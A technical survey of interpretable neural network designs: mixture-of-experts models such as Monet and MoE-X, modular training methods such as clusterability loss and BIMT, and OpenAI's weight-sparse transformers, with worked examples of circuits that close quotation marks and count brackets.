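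Monet assembles its experts from halves. In one version, a layer stores 512 first halves, with incoming weights $U_i$, and 512 second halves, with outgoing weights $V_j$. Any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. With $\sigma$ for the neurons' activation function and constant terms left out, the expert $(i, j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, \sigma(U_i x)$$

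One router scores the first halves and another scores the second halves. An expert's share is the product of its two scores, $g_i g'_j$, so the sum over all pairs can be rearranged:

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i g'_j V_j\, \sigma(U_i x) = \sum_j g'_j V_j \Big( \sum_i g_i\, \sigma(U_i x) \Big)$$

The right-hand side uses each half only once, which makes the layer practical to compute. It also shows that the experts are not independent. If the routers choose first halves 3 and 8 and second halves 5 and 9, all four combinations become active, and both second halves receive the same mixture from the first halves. A real layer repeats the routing several times in parallel and adds the results. In sample output that Park and colleagues published with their code, between 11 and 102 experts were active per token.

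Their better version splits each expert into a left and a right half instead. They compared it with dense Llama-style models at three sizes, training all of them on 100 billion tokens. Monet's average score on eight benchmarks was 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower, although it had 8 to 10% more parameters. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest gap was 1.7 points.

Park and colleagues tested whether the experts specialise by deleting some of them. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router chose it at least twice as readily for that subject as for any other. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on chemistry questions and by 2.4 points on biology questions, the next largest change. For law, the drop was only 0.8 points. These models had little knowledge to lose, since the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet answers about 35% of such questions correctly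 and guessing gives 25%.

The effect was clearer in a model trained on code. Removing its Python experts reduced the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average drop of 1.1 points for five other languages.

The deletions show that Monet stores some subjects in separable groups of experts, but not that each expert has one meaning. Every expert in the chemistry group could still mix several chemical concepts. The published examples also don't fit their labels neatly. Park and colleagues describe one expert as responding to "Bay" in the geographical sense, as in "Bay Area", but seven of its ten strongest responses are to "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities.

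### MoE-X: preferring experts with few active neurons

Yang and colleagues kept the number of experts small and made the neurons inside them activate sparsely. Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU neurons, which cut the average number of active neurons in their chess models from about 4,091 to about 166.

MoE-X also has an unusual router, which sends each token to the experts where it should activate the fewest neurons. Counting the active neurons would mean running every expert, which routing is meant to avoid, so the router estimates the number. For each input channel $i$, it calculates the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the weights that connect the channel to the expert's neurons. If these weights follow a bell curve, so does the total input to a neuron, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$:

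$$m = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad s^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

A ReLU neuron is active when its total input is positive, which has probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with 2,048 neurons and $m/s = -1$ should have about 0.159 × 2,048 ≈ 325 active, and one with $m/s = 0$ should have 1,024. The router gives the first a higher score. Real weights need not be normally distributed, but the router's scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the number of neurons that fired.

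It is less obvious why an expert with few active neurons should suit the token. An expert in which no neurons fired would get the best score but contribute nothing, and only the prediction loss discourages this.

Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on written records of chess games because the board position provides concepts with known values. In the table, "coverage" is the score of the neuron that best detects each board property, averaged over the properties. "Reconstruction" is how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together. All the models use the same number of parameters per token.

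| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 design | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, first and second halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary experts, 2 of 8 active | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, 2 of 8 active | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet, both designed to be interpretable, scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that dependence between Monet's experts lowered its score. The test may also be unfair to Monet, since it measures properties of a chessboard and Monet's designers looked for subjects and languages.

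Ordinary experts account for nearly all the gain in coverage. Part of that gain may come just from having more neurons, because coverage uses the best neuron for each property and the models with eight experts have four times as many neurons as the dense one. In an earlier set of runs, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per block reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X, though the two sets of runs may not be comparable.

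The improvement in reconstruction comes mostly from the ReLU neurons. Adding them to ordinary experts raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829, and the special router then added only 0.011. Without ReLU neurons, the router lowered coverage from 0.424 to 0.404.

On ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for the small GPT-2 and 18.4 for a model with ordinary experts, but it used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million. In an automated interpretability test, its neurons scored about as well as the latents of a sparse autoencoder attached to GPT-2, and a larger MoE-X scored higher. The autoencoder raised GPT-2's perplexity to 31.6, while MoE-X's neurons can be read without raising its perplexity.

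### Whether ordinary experts have single meanings

Developers built most mixture-of-experts models for efficiency, so these models show what routing does without any effort to make it readable. Researchers disagree about how readable they are. Korznikov and colleagues write that the active units of such models "remain polysemantic", citing a 2026 paper by Guo and others on expert specialisation. Park and colleagues applied their twofold rule to OLMoE, an open model with ordinary experts, and found no expert that specialised in any of the 14 subjects.

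Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found less superposition in networks with experts than in dense networks. They trained very small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then restore them. A dense network packed several features into each number. Networks with experts and the same total size packed in fewer, approaching one feature per number as the number of experts grew. The dense networks restored the features more accurately, but the gap in accuracy shrank with more experts.

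Less superposition did not give every expert a clear meaning. In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with ten experts each and counted the features each expert represented cleanly, meaning that the feature's direction did not overlap with others. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one and 152 represented two or more. A feature's direction can still span several neurons, so even an expert that represents a feature cleanly may contain polysemantic neurons.

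In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined neurons in 12 language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or features of computer code, they looked for the one neuron that best detected it. Neurons inside experts were consistently better detectors than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

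The method takes the best neuron from any expert in any layer, which favours models with many neurons. Size can't fully explain OLMoE's results, because it also beat a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters. But a neuron that detects one of the 58 concepts well may also respond to things not on the list.

Herbst and colleagues also ran an automated interpretability test on whole experts, with each label based on the 20 texts in which the expert had the largest effect. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1. The labels name narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. To check the labels, the researchers wrote sentences that should activate 30 of OLMoE's experts. In most cases, the target expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router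 left it out 80% of the time. However, like the ratings of SoLU neurons, the labels are based on the strongest examples.

This partly explains why Park and colleagues found no specialists in OLMoE. They looked for experts that specialize in school subjects, but an expert that closes brackets will be active on both physics and economics text.

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue against labelling single experts, which they consider polysemantic largely on the basis of earlier studies. They instead follow each token's top-ranked expert through successive layers. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, tokens that share a path through nine middle layers tend to have the same function. For example, "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning share a path. In another model, the colon takes visibly different paths in a time of day, before a list and in Python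 code.

A path is bound to be more specific than an expert. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, so few tokens share any given one. It is still informative that so many paths group tokens by function across languages, because narrow groups could instead have consisted of one repeated word. Grouping tokens by the part of the residual stream that the router can't read mostly produced groups of that kind, with an average of 1.1 different tokens in a sample of ten, compared with 4.3 for the part it can read.

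### What decides whether a cluster has one meaning

Chaudhari and colleagues explain that features can interfere only if the router sends them to the same expert, so adding experts reduces interference. They describe a network without superposition, which has one expert for every set of features that can occur together. If five of 100 features were present at a time, it would need about 75 million experts. Real models therefore have to group some inputs, and training determines which.

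Codebooks show how training makes this choice. In the early layers of the artificial task, most codes responded to a single state. Later on, different states often shared a code, even though the last MLP codebook used only 247 of its 10,000 codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that states with a shared code tend to have similar continuations. The prediction loss rewards separating two inputs only if they call for different outputs, so the network has little reason to give such states separate codes. (Some sharing may also be a fault of training, since codes, like top-k units, can go dead.)

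Training puts less pressure on experts than on codes to separate inputs that need different outputs. A code adds the same vector for every input in its cluster, so grouping such inputs immediately raises the loss. An expert can process them together because its neurons can respond differently to each kind. The neurons can then be fairly specific even when the expert as a whole handles a mix of inputs, which would reconcile some of the conflicting results.

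Whether a cluster seems to have one meaning also depends on the categories people use to interpret it. A late code that covers several states looks polysemantic to someone labeling codes by state, but it may have a single meaning to someone labeling them by which digits come next.

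## Separating neurons into groups: modular training

In a mixture-of-experts model, the designer builds the groups of neurons and a router chooses among them. Modular training instead starts from an ordinary network and penalises connections between groups. The penalty is meant to produce clusters, also called modules, that barely interact, so that a person can study one without keeping track of the others.

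### Measuring how much groups interact

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how well trained networks divide into groups, using a clustering method that later work adapted. They treat a network as a graph in which the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm called spectral clustering looks for groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. The score for a division into groups $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ is the normalised cut, or n-cut, which they took from a 2000 paper by Shi and Malik:

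$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the strengths of all the connections at each neuron in the group, so it counts connections within the group twice. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses between groups.

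Filan and colleagues usually looked for 12 groups of neurons. In small classifiers of handwritten digits, about 84% of the connection strength crossed between groups, compared with roughly 92% for 12 equal groups chosen at random. Large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Training therefore produces more grouping than chance would, but the groups are far from separate.

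They then tried to increase the separation by penalizing certain eigenvalues of the graph, which are small when the graph divides easily. In networks with 90% of their weights pruned, the penalty reduced the crossing share from 59% to 46%, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the crossing share fell from 84% to 74% and accuracy did not fall. But shuffled copies of those unpruned networks had a crossing share of only 68%, so the penalty seems to have changed the sizes of the weights more than it grouped them.

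### Rewarding separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measure the share of connection strength that stays inside clusters. They apply it to one layer of weights at a time, and each cluster contains some of the layer's input neurons and some of its output neurons. They want large weights to count for more than small ones. Squaring the weights does this, and also stops negative weights from cancelling positive ones:

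$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Take a layer with four input neurons (rows) and four output neurons (columns). The first two of each form one cluster, and the last two form the other. The matrix on the right is the same layer after the cross-cluster weights have shrunk to a tenth of their size:

$$\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 4 & 3 & 2 & 1\\ 3 & 4 & 1 & 2\\ \hline 2 & 1 & 4 & 3\\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \end{array}\right) \;\to\; \left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 4 & 3 & 0.2 & 0.1\\ 3 & 4 & 0.1 & 0.2\\ \hline 0.2 & 0.1 & 4 & 3\\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 3 & 4 \end{array}\right)$$

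| | Squares inside clusters | Squares between clusters | Clusterability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 100/120 ≈ 0.83 |
| After | 100 | 0.2 | 100/100.2 ≈ 0.998 |

Without squaring, the scores would be 0.70 (one minus the n-cut's crossing share of 0.30) and 0.96. A score close to 1 means that the connections between clusters are weak but not necessarily zero, whereas most connections in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are exactly zero.

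Ordinary networks score poorly. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier paper on the same method, used spectral clustering to divide a layer of a small image classifier into two clusters. The score was about 0.6, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from two random halves, and it fell as the number of clusters rose.

The remedy is to reward clusterability during training:

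$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} - \lambda C$$

The 2024 paper calls the added term the "enmeshment loss", and the 2025 paper calls it the clusterability loss. Both papers list $\lambda = 20$ among their settings. Because $C$ is a ratio, shrinking every weight in the layer by the same factor doesn't change it. Training can raise $C$ only by changing the balance between internal and cross-cluster weights.

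The program also has to know which neurons belong together. In 2024, the researchers trained the network for one pass through the data, let spectral clustering choose the groups and then added the new loss. In 2025, they simply cut the list of neurons into equal blocks, so that with 64 neurons and four clusters, the first 16 neurons form a cluster. In a new network this choice is harmless, because the neurons are interchangeable before training. In a language model that has already been trained, the neurons have jobs, and an arbitrary division cuts across them. Fine-tuning nevertheless separated the blocks in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters:

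| Clusters | Expected by chance | Before fine-tuning | After two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

### What the clusters learned

Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance on the models and tasks they tried. Their image classifiers were small. The one for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, had a single convolutional layer and 64 neurons on each side of the clustered layer. In the 2024 paper, they report that its accuracy was above 95% for every category. A network this small would not normally come close to that on new photographs, so the figure probably refers to the training images, where a loss of accuracy would be harder to see.

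To measure circuit size, the researchers pruned each network down to the parameters it needed for one category. On CIFAR-10, the circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the difference ranged from 8% to 68% and averaged about 38%. The clustered network would have somewhat smaller circuits whatever its clusters had learned, because with four clusters the loss pushes three quarters of the layer's weights towards zero, and pruning can then remove them with little effect on accuracy. A network with equally many small weights scattered at random would be a better comparison.

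They also switched clusters off by setting their activations to zero. Cluster 1 could recognise trucks with the other three clusters off, and the network recognised trucks badly when only cluster 1 was off. This is good evidence that cluster 1 handles trucks. Another cluster mainly served ships and also helped with airplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest this is because all three have a pointed front. But photographs of all three also tend to contain a lot of blue, and switching the cluster off doesn't show whether it responds to the shape or the colour.

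For modular addition, a small transformer was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier researchers had found that ordinary transformers solve this task by representing numbers with sines and cosines. The clustered model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input tokens, showed a very similar pattern, so it probably uses the same method. The embeddings don't show how the computation is divided among the clusters.

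The language-model result is weaker than it looks. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with four clusters, kept only test cases that the intact model predicted correctly, and then tested the model with only one cluster on at a time. In the ordinary fine-tuned model, about 30% of the predictions failed whichever cluster was left on, compared with only about 1% in the modular model. They describe most predictions in the modular model as needing one or two clusters, but their appendix explains that "one" means that one cluster failed alone and the other three each succeeded.

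If three clusters can each make a prediction alone, they are interchangeable for that prediction, which is almost the opposite of specialisation. The prediction may also depend little on the layer, since the residual stream carries information past the layer whether its neurons are on or off. Switching off all four clusters at once would test whether the prediction needs the layer.

### Placing neurons in space

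Brain-Inspired Modular Training, or BIMT, does not fix the groups in advance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, started from the observation that a long connection in a brain takes up energy and space, while an artificial network pays nothing for distance. They therefore gave every neuron a position. In the simplest version, each layer is a horizontal row and the rows are stacked. The length $d_{ij}$ of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus the gap between the rows, and training minimises

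$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

A similar term penalises the constants that neurons add to their inputs. If all connections had the same length, the penalty on their weights would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Suppose the gap between rows is 0.1. A connection straight up has length 0.1, and one that also crosses a horizontal distance of 1 has length 1.1. For the same weight, the penalty on the longer connection is 11 times as large, so training keeps that connection only if it lowers the prediction loss considerably. Neurons that work together therefore tend to end up close to one another.

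Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, because it adjusts weights gradually and cannot move a neuron to another place in its row. Every 200 steps, the program therefore looks for swaps within the row for the neurons with the largest total weights. It swaps two neurons, along with all their connections, if this lowers the total penalty on connections. A swap doesn't change the network's output.

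Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on eight small tasks, each of which took at most two hours on a laptop-class processor. The table compares BIMT with ordinary training and with a plain L1 penalty, with results averaged over five random seeds. "Modularity" is a standard graph score that measures how much more of the connection weight lies inside groups than would be expected in a random arrangement. Losses are multiplied by 1,000.

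| Task | Loss or accuracy: ordinary / L1 / BIMT | Modularity: ordinary / L1 / BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | 5.2 / 7.9 / 7.4 | 0.207 / 0.512 / 0.581 |
| Formulas with shared parts | 0.011 / 0.012 / 0.080 | 0.151 / 0.456 / 0.543 |
| A formula inside another | 0.12 / 0.18 / 1.3 | 0.145 / 0.328 / 0.392 |
| Separating two crescents of points | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.291 / 0.289 / 0.338 |
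| Modular addition | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.194 / 0.435 / 0.535 |
| Combining reorderings of four objects | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.129 / 0.371 / 0.634 |
| Inferring a slope from one example | 0.078 / 0.072 / 0.18 | 0.085 / 0.083 / 0.161 |
| MNIST digits | 98.5% / 98.4% / 98.2% | 0.073 / 0.099 / 0.238 |

Accuracy drops very little, but the losses on two of the formula tasks are about 7 and 11 times as high as with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues call the drop "modest", which is fair insofar as the errors remain small in absolute terms. Plain L1 also accounts for most of the gain in modularity on the formula tasks. BIMT's additions matter more for the reorderings and MNIST.

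On some tasks the resulting diagrams are very easy to read. A network trained to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$, which share no variables, split into two unconnected halves. In another, trained to compute the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$, the third hidden layer kept a single active neuron, whose activation closely followed the quantity under the square root. The network for the two crescents had only six useful hidden neurons, few enough for Liu and colleagues to write the whole network as a formula and check what each connection did by deleting it.

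### Whether a separate group is an understandable one

In the modular-addition network, BIMT produced three modules that look separate in the diagram, but removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module probably supplies partial evidence, and the answer appears only when the network adds the three together. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each module could produce the answer by itself, the network would still be right after losing one. A person can trace each module's wiring separately but has to study all three to explain an answer.

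The slope task is a similar case within a group. The network is given one pair of numbers, $x$ and $y = wx$, and has to apply the same slope $w$ to a new $x$. Several of the network's few active neurons were related to $w$, but no single neuron determined it, because pairs of neurons encoded it jointly and non-linearly.

Separation may also make neurons more polysemantic. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer, and so the number of concepts it can hold in superposition, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Golechha and colleagues argue that dividing a layer into clusters therefore leaves far fewer directions for people to search. But the layer can then also hold fewer concepts, so if the network still needs as many as before, it has to crowd them into the smaller clusters or do without some.

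Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, raises the same concern about BIMT and calls it the biggest threat to interpretability. His experiment does not settle it. He trained MNIST classifiers in five ways and searched each for a "circle detection" circuit by finding neurons whose activations on an 8 made the network treat a 3 more like an 8. The BIMT circuit left out 98.6% of its network, and the L1 circuit left out 95.5%. The BIMT circuit also reproduced its network's outputs more closely, with an average difference of 1.27, against 2.34 for L1 and 8.94 for the dense network. For "straight lines", the differences were about equal, at 1.33 for BIMT and 1.38 for L1.

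These differences are measured in the units of each network's own outputs. A penalty on weights may shrink the outputs and therefore the differences, so the comparison with the dense network is hard to interpret. The circuit may also distinguish 8s from 3s by something other than circles. The search was less than 3% faster with BIMT, while swapping raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower.

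BIMT's clear advantage over L1 alone is a layout that people can see. IAIFI, the institute where Liu and colleagues developed the method, describes a follow-up on recurrent networks trained on 20 cognitive tasks. Recurrent networks feed their activations back into themselves. With L1 alone, neurons with similar functions formed groups, but their positions were scattered at random. BIMT placed them together. This helps a person looking at a picture of the network, but matters less to a program that can find scattered groups.

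Both methods assume that a module consists of whole neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) dispute this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained a recurrent network on several tasks and tried to disrupt each of two unrelated tasks without disrupting the other. Their score for success was 0.00 when they removed neurons, but 0.37 when they first rotated the activations and removed some of the resulting directions. A low clusterability score therefore shows that a network's neurons are entangled, but its computations may still be separable. However, the researchers had to choose the two tasks before they could learn the rotation. Modular training doesn't require people to specify tasks or subjects in advance, unlike methods such as gradient routing, in which people choose the subject each group handles. Groups can also form among ordinary neurons. *Modular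 Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tasks fall into four clusters based on the overlap between the neurons language models use for them. These clusters match the tasks' domains, and the paper reports that similar wording in the prompts does not explain this.

### Larger models

Neither method has good evidence that it works at scale. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, writing that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well". They refer readers to the 2025 paper for corrected results, though its February version still contains the same CIFAR-10 circuit sizes. The high scores for Pythia-70m show that the loss can separate the weights of a small language model, but they do not measure how well the model still predicts text or whether anyone can say what its clusters do.

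The only transformer trained with BIMT has two layers, and transformers make its swaps harder. Because all the layers share the residual stream, swapping two of its channels means swapping them in every layer at once. Neurons inside an attention head can be swapped only with others in the same head. Liu and colleagues also removed LayerNorm, because rescaling the activations works against sparsity. Removing it did not harm the two-layer model, but they had no principled replacement for deeper models.

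The diagrams are also sensitive to small changes in the network's initial weights. Random changes of about one millionth produced a modular-addition network with noticeably different connections, although the overall tree shape was similar. In a network small enough to draw, a person can check whether two diagrams give the same explanation. Liu and colleagues name scale and this sensitivity as their two main unsolved problems.

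## Removing most connections: OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Modular training weakens the connections between groups of neurons but leaves most of them in place. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed connections by training transformers in which nearly all weights are exactly zero. A neuron with few connections can use only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels.

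### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code written by other OpenAI models. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. The training program uses AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that bases each adjustment on running averages of past gradients. After every adjustment, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

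Here is one step for a matrix that may keep three of its six weights (the changes are much larger than in real training):

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0&0\\0&-0.50&0.30\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\text{AdamW}}\begin{pmatrix}0.88&0.02&-0.31\\0.01&-0.52&0.29\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\text{keep 3}}\begin{pmatrix}0.88&0&-0.31\\0&-0.52&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The connection with weight 0.30 has disappeared, and a new one with weight −0.31 has replaced it. AdamW also updates the zero weights, so a removed connection can return, but only if a single step moves its weight from zero to a larger magnitude than that of the weakest surviving connection. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores different patterns of connections less efficiently than it could.

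Training starts with a dense network. In a typical run, the share of non-zero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, so about half the weights are still non-zero a quarter of the way through. For the largest and sparsest models, the decline lasts for the first 80% of training. The share then stays at its target, which is about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. This gradual reduction lowered the final loss, but only when the researchers also made the adjustments to the weights larger as the network became sparser. The random gates of Louizos and colleagues gave a slightly higher loss than this method at every level of sparsity.

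The limit also covers the token embeddings and the constants that neurons add to their inputs. Designers can therefore widen a network without increasing the number of non-zero weights.

### Sparse activations and a table of token pairs

The models also have mild activation sparsity. Whenever an attention or MLP block reads from the residual stream, computes its internal activations or writes a result, a top-k step keeps only the quarter of the values that are largest in absolute terms, so a read from 2,048 channels keeps 512. The Sparse Transformer's limit is far stricter. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity gave smaller circuits for the same loss, but too much worsened the trade-off between circuit size and loss. Sparser weights also concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer channels, although the stream itself is not directly constrained to be sparse.

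The models have one deliberately dense part, a bigram table that stores a number for every possible pair of successive tokens. Their vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table holds about 4.2 million numbers. At each position, the model looks up the current token's row and adds its 2,048 numbers to the scores for the next token. Without the table, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The table lowers the loss and is easy to understand, since each number is the amount one token adds to another's score.

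The table is a sizable addition, however. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the public release of one of the models, has about 0.4 billion weights. If 99% of them are zero, the table contains roughly as many numbers as the rest of the network has non-zero weights.

### Twenty tasks and a search for circuits

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. Six of them are:

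| Task | Choice |
|---|---|
| Quotes | Close a string with a single or a double quotation mark |
| Brackets | Close a list with one bracket or two |
| Variable type | Continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string |
| File opening | Open a file for reading or writing, judging by its name |
| Loop type | Continue with `in` for a "for" loop or a colon for a "while" loop |
| Loop variables | Use `range` for one variable or `enumerate` for two |

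They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. The search works on nodes, each of which is one neuron, one entry of an attention head's internal vectors, or one channel as a block reads or writes it. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes, so a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

Each node has a switch, or mask. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. The pruning program learns the switches by minimising

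$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes switched on}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly it favours small circuits. It gets a gradient through the switches with a variant of the straight-through estimator. A switch has the same setting for every prompt and every token, so the circuit has to work on the whole task and not just on one example.

The program keeps only as many nodes as are needed to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Splitting the probability evenly between the two choices would give a loss of 0.69. Good settings for the search are hard to find, so the researchers ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task. They also let the program rescale the pruned model's final scores, and write that they are unsure whether this is principled.

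They measure interpretability by the number of edges in a circuit, taking the geometric mean across tasks so that a few very large circuits do not dominate. By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python code.

Some of that difference may come from how edges are counted. The program removes nodes but not individual edges. If a circuit in a dense model keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read them, all 100 edges between them count, even if only a few matter. In a sparse model, most of those edges don't exist. In a replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. The difference on the third was weaker and less consistent.

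Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, switching off only the circuit, and the model then did the tasks very badly. This check is useful because a model can have several ways of producing an answer, as the Sparse Transformer did with "mirror". But the test shows only that the model needs the circuit's nodes. They may still do something different in the full model than in the pruned one, as Drori found in several cases.

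### Closing a quotation mark

The researchers studied three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit relies on attention, which works as follows. Each token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The match between the query and a token's key determines how much weight that token gets, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. With one number for each, and leaving out a scaling factor, the output is

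$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q k_m}}$$

where $q$ is the query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $a_j$ is its weight.

In the task, the bracket and quotation mark that open the string form a single token. The embedding of the double-quote token is active in one channel, and that of the single-quote token in another. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine these channels. The first is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The second is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes, so it records the type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value.

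When the model reaches the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. Suppose the query is 4, the opening token has a key of 2, and nine other tokens have keys of 0. The opening token then gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 9e^{0}} = \frac{2981}{2990} \approx 0.997$$

If its value is +1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +1 or −1. A positive output makes a closing double quotation mark more likely, and a negative output makes a closing single quotation mark more likely.

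According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the circuit uses five residual stream channels. If each neuron reads both quotation-mark channels, there are four edges into the neurons, two out of them, two into the attention head and one out of it, which matches the count of nine edges.

Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by holding it fixed on all kinds of Python code. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore captures most of what the query does.

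The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses. The researchers are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit just by following its connections, without starting from a task. One of the circuit's nodes also keeps its meaning on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers note that they hand-picked this example and that other nodes in the circuit are less consistent.

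### Counting brackets

A Python list can contain other lists. A flat list such as `[1, 2]` ends in one bracket, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` ends in two. To choose the correct ending, the model must track how deeply the list is nested.

The embedding of an opening bracket is active in three channels. In the third layer, an attention head adds these channels to form its value, which is therefore high at each opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight. It then writes the average of the values so far to a channel that represents the depth of the list.

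A head two layers later turns the depth into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, an extra term in the denominator that takes up attention without adding anything to the output. If the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention, so the head outputs almost nothing. If the depth is high enough, attention moves to the tokens and the head raises the probability of a double closing bracket.

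The weak point is that the model averages where it should count. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among ten, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. An attention sink reduces this problem. In a talk on the work, Gao compared the sink to about 100 extra tokens, which make the total number of tokens vary less in relative terms. With a value of 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the averages are:

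| List | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average without sink | Average with sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.0091 |
| Nested | 2 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.0182 |
| Nested, longer | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.0167 |
| Nested, very long | 2 | 120 | 0.017 | 0.0091 |

The sink lets the model tell a 20-token nested list from a short flat one, but at 120 tokens the averages are equal again.

Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict two mistakes. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the model close the list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should make it use only one. The model made both mistakes. The long-list mistake occurred in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, and it closely tracked the depth channel's activation.

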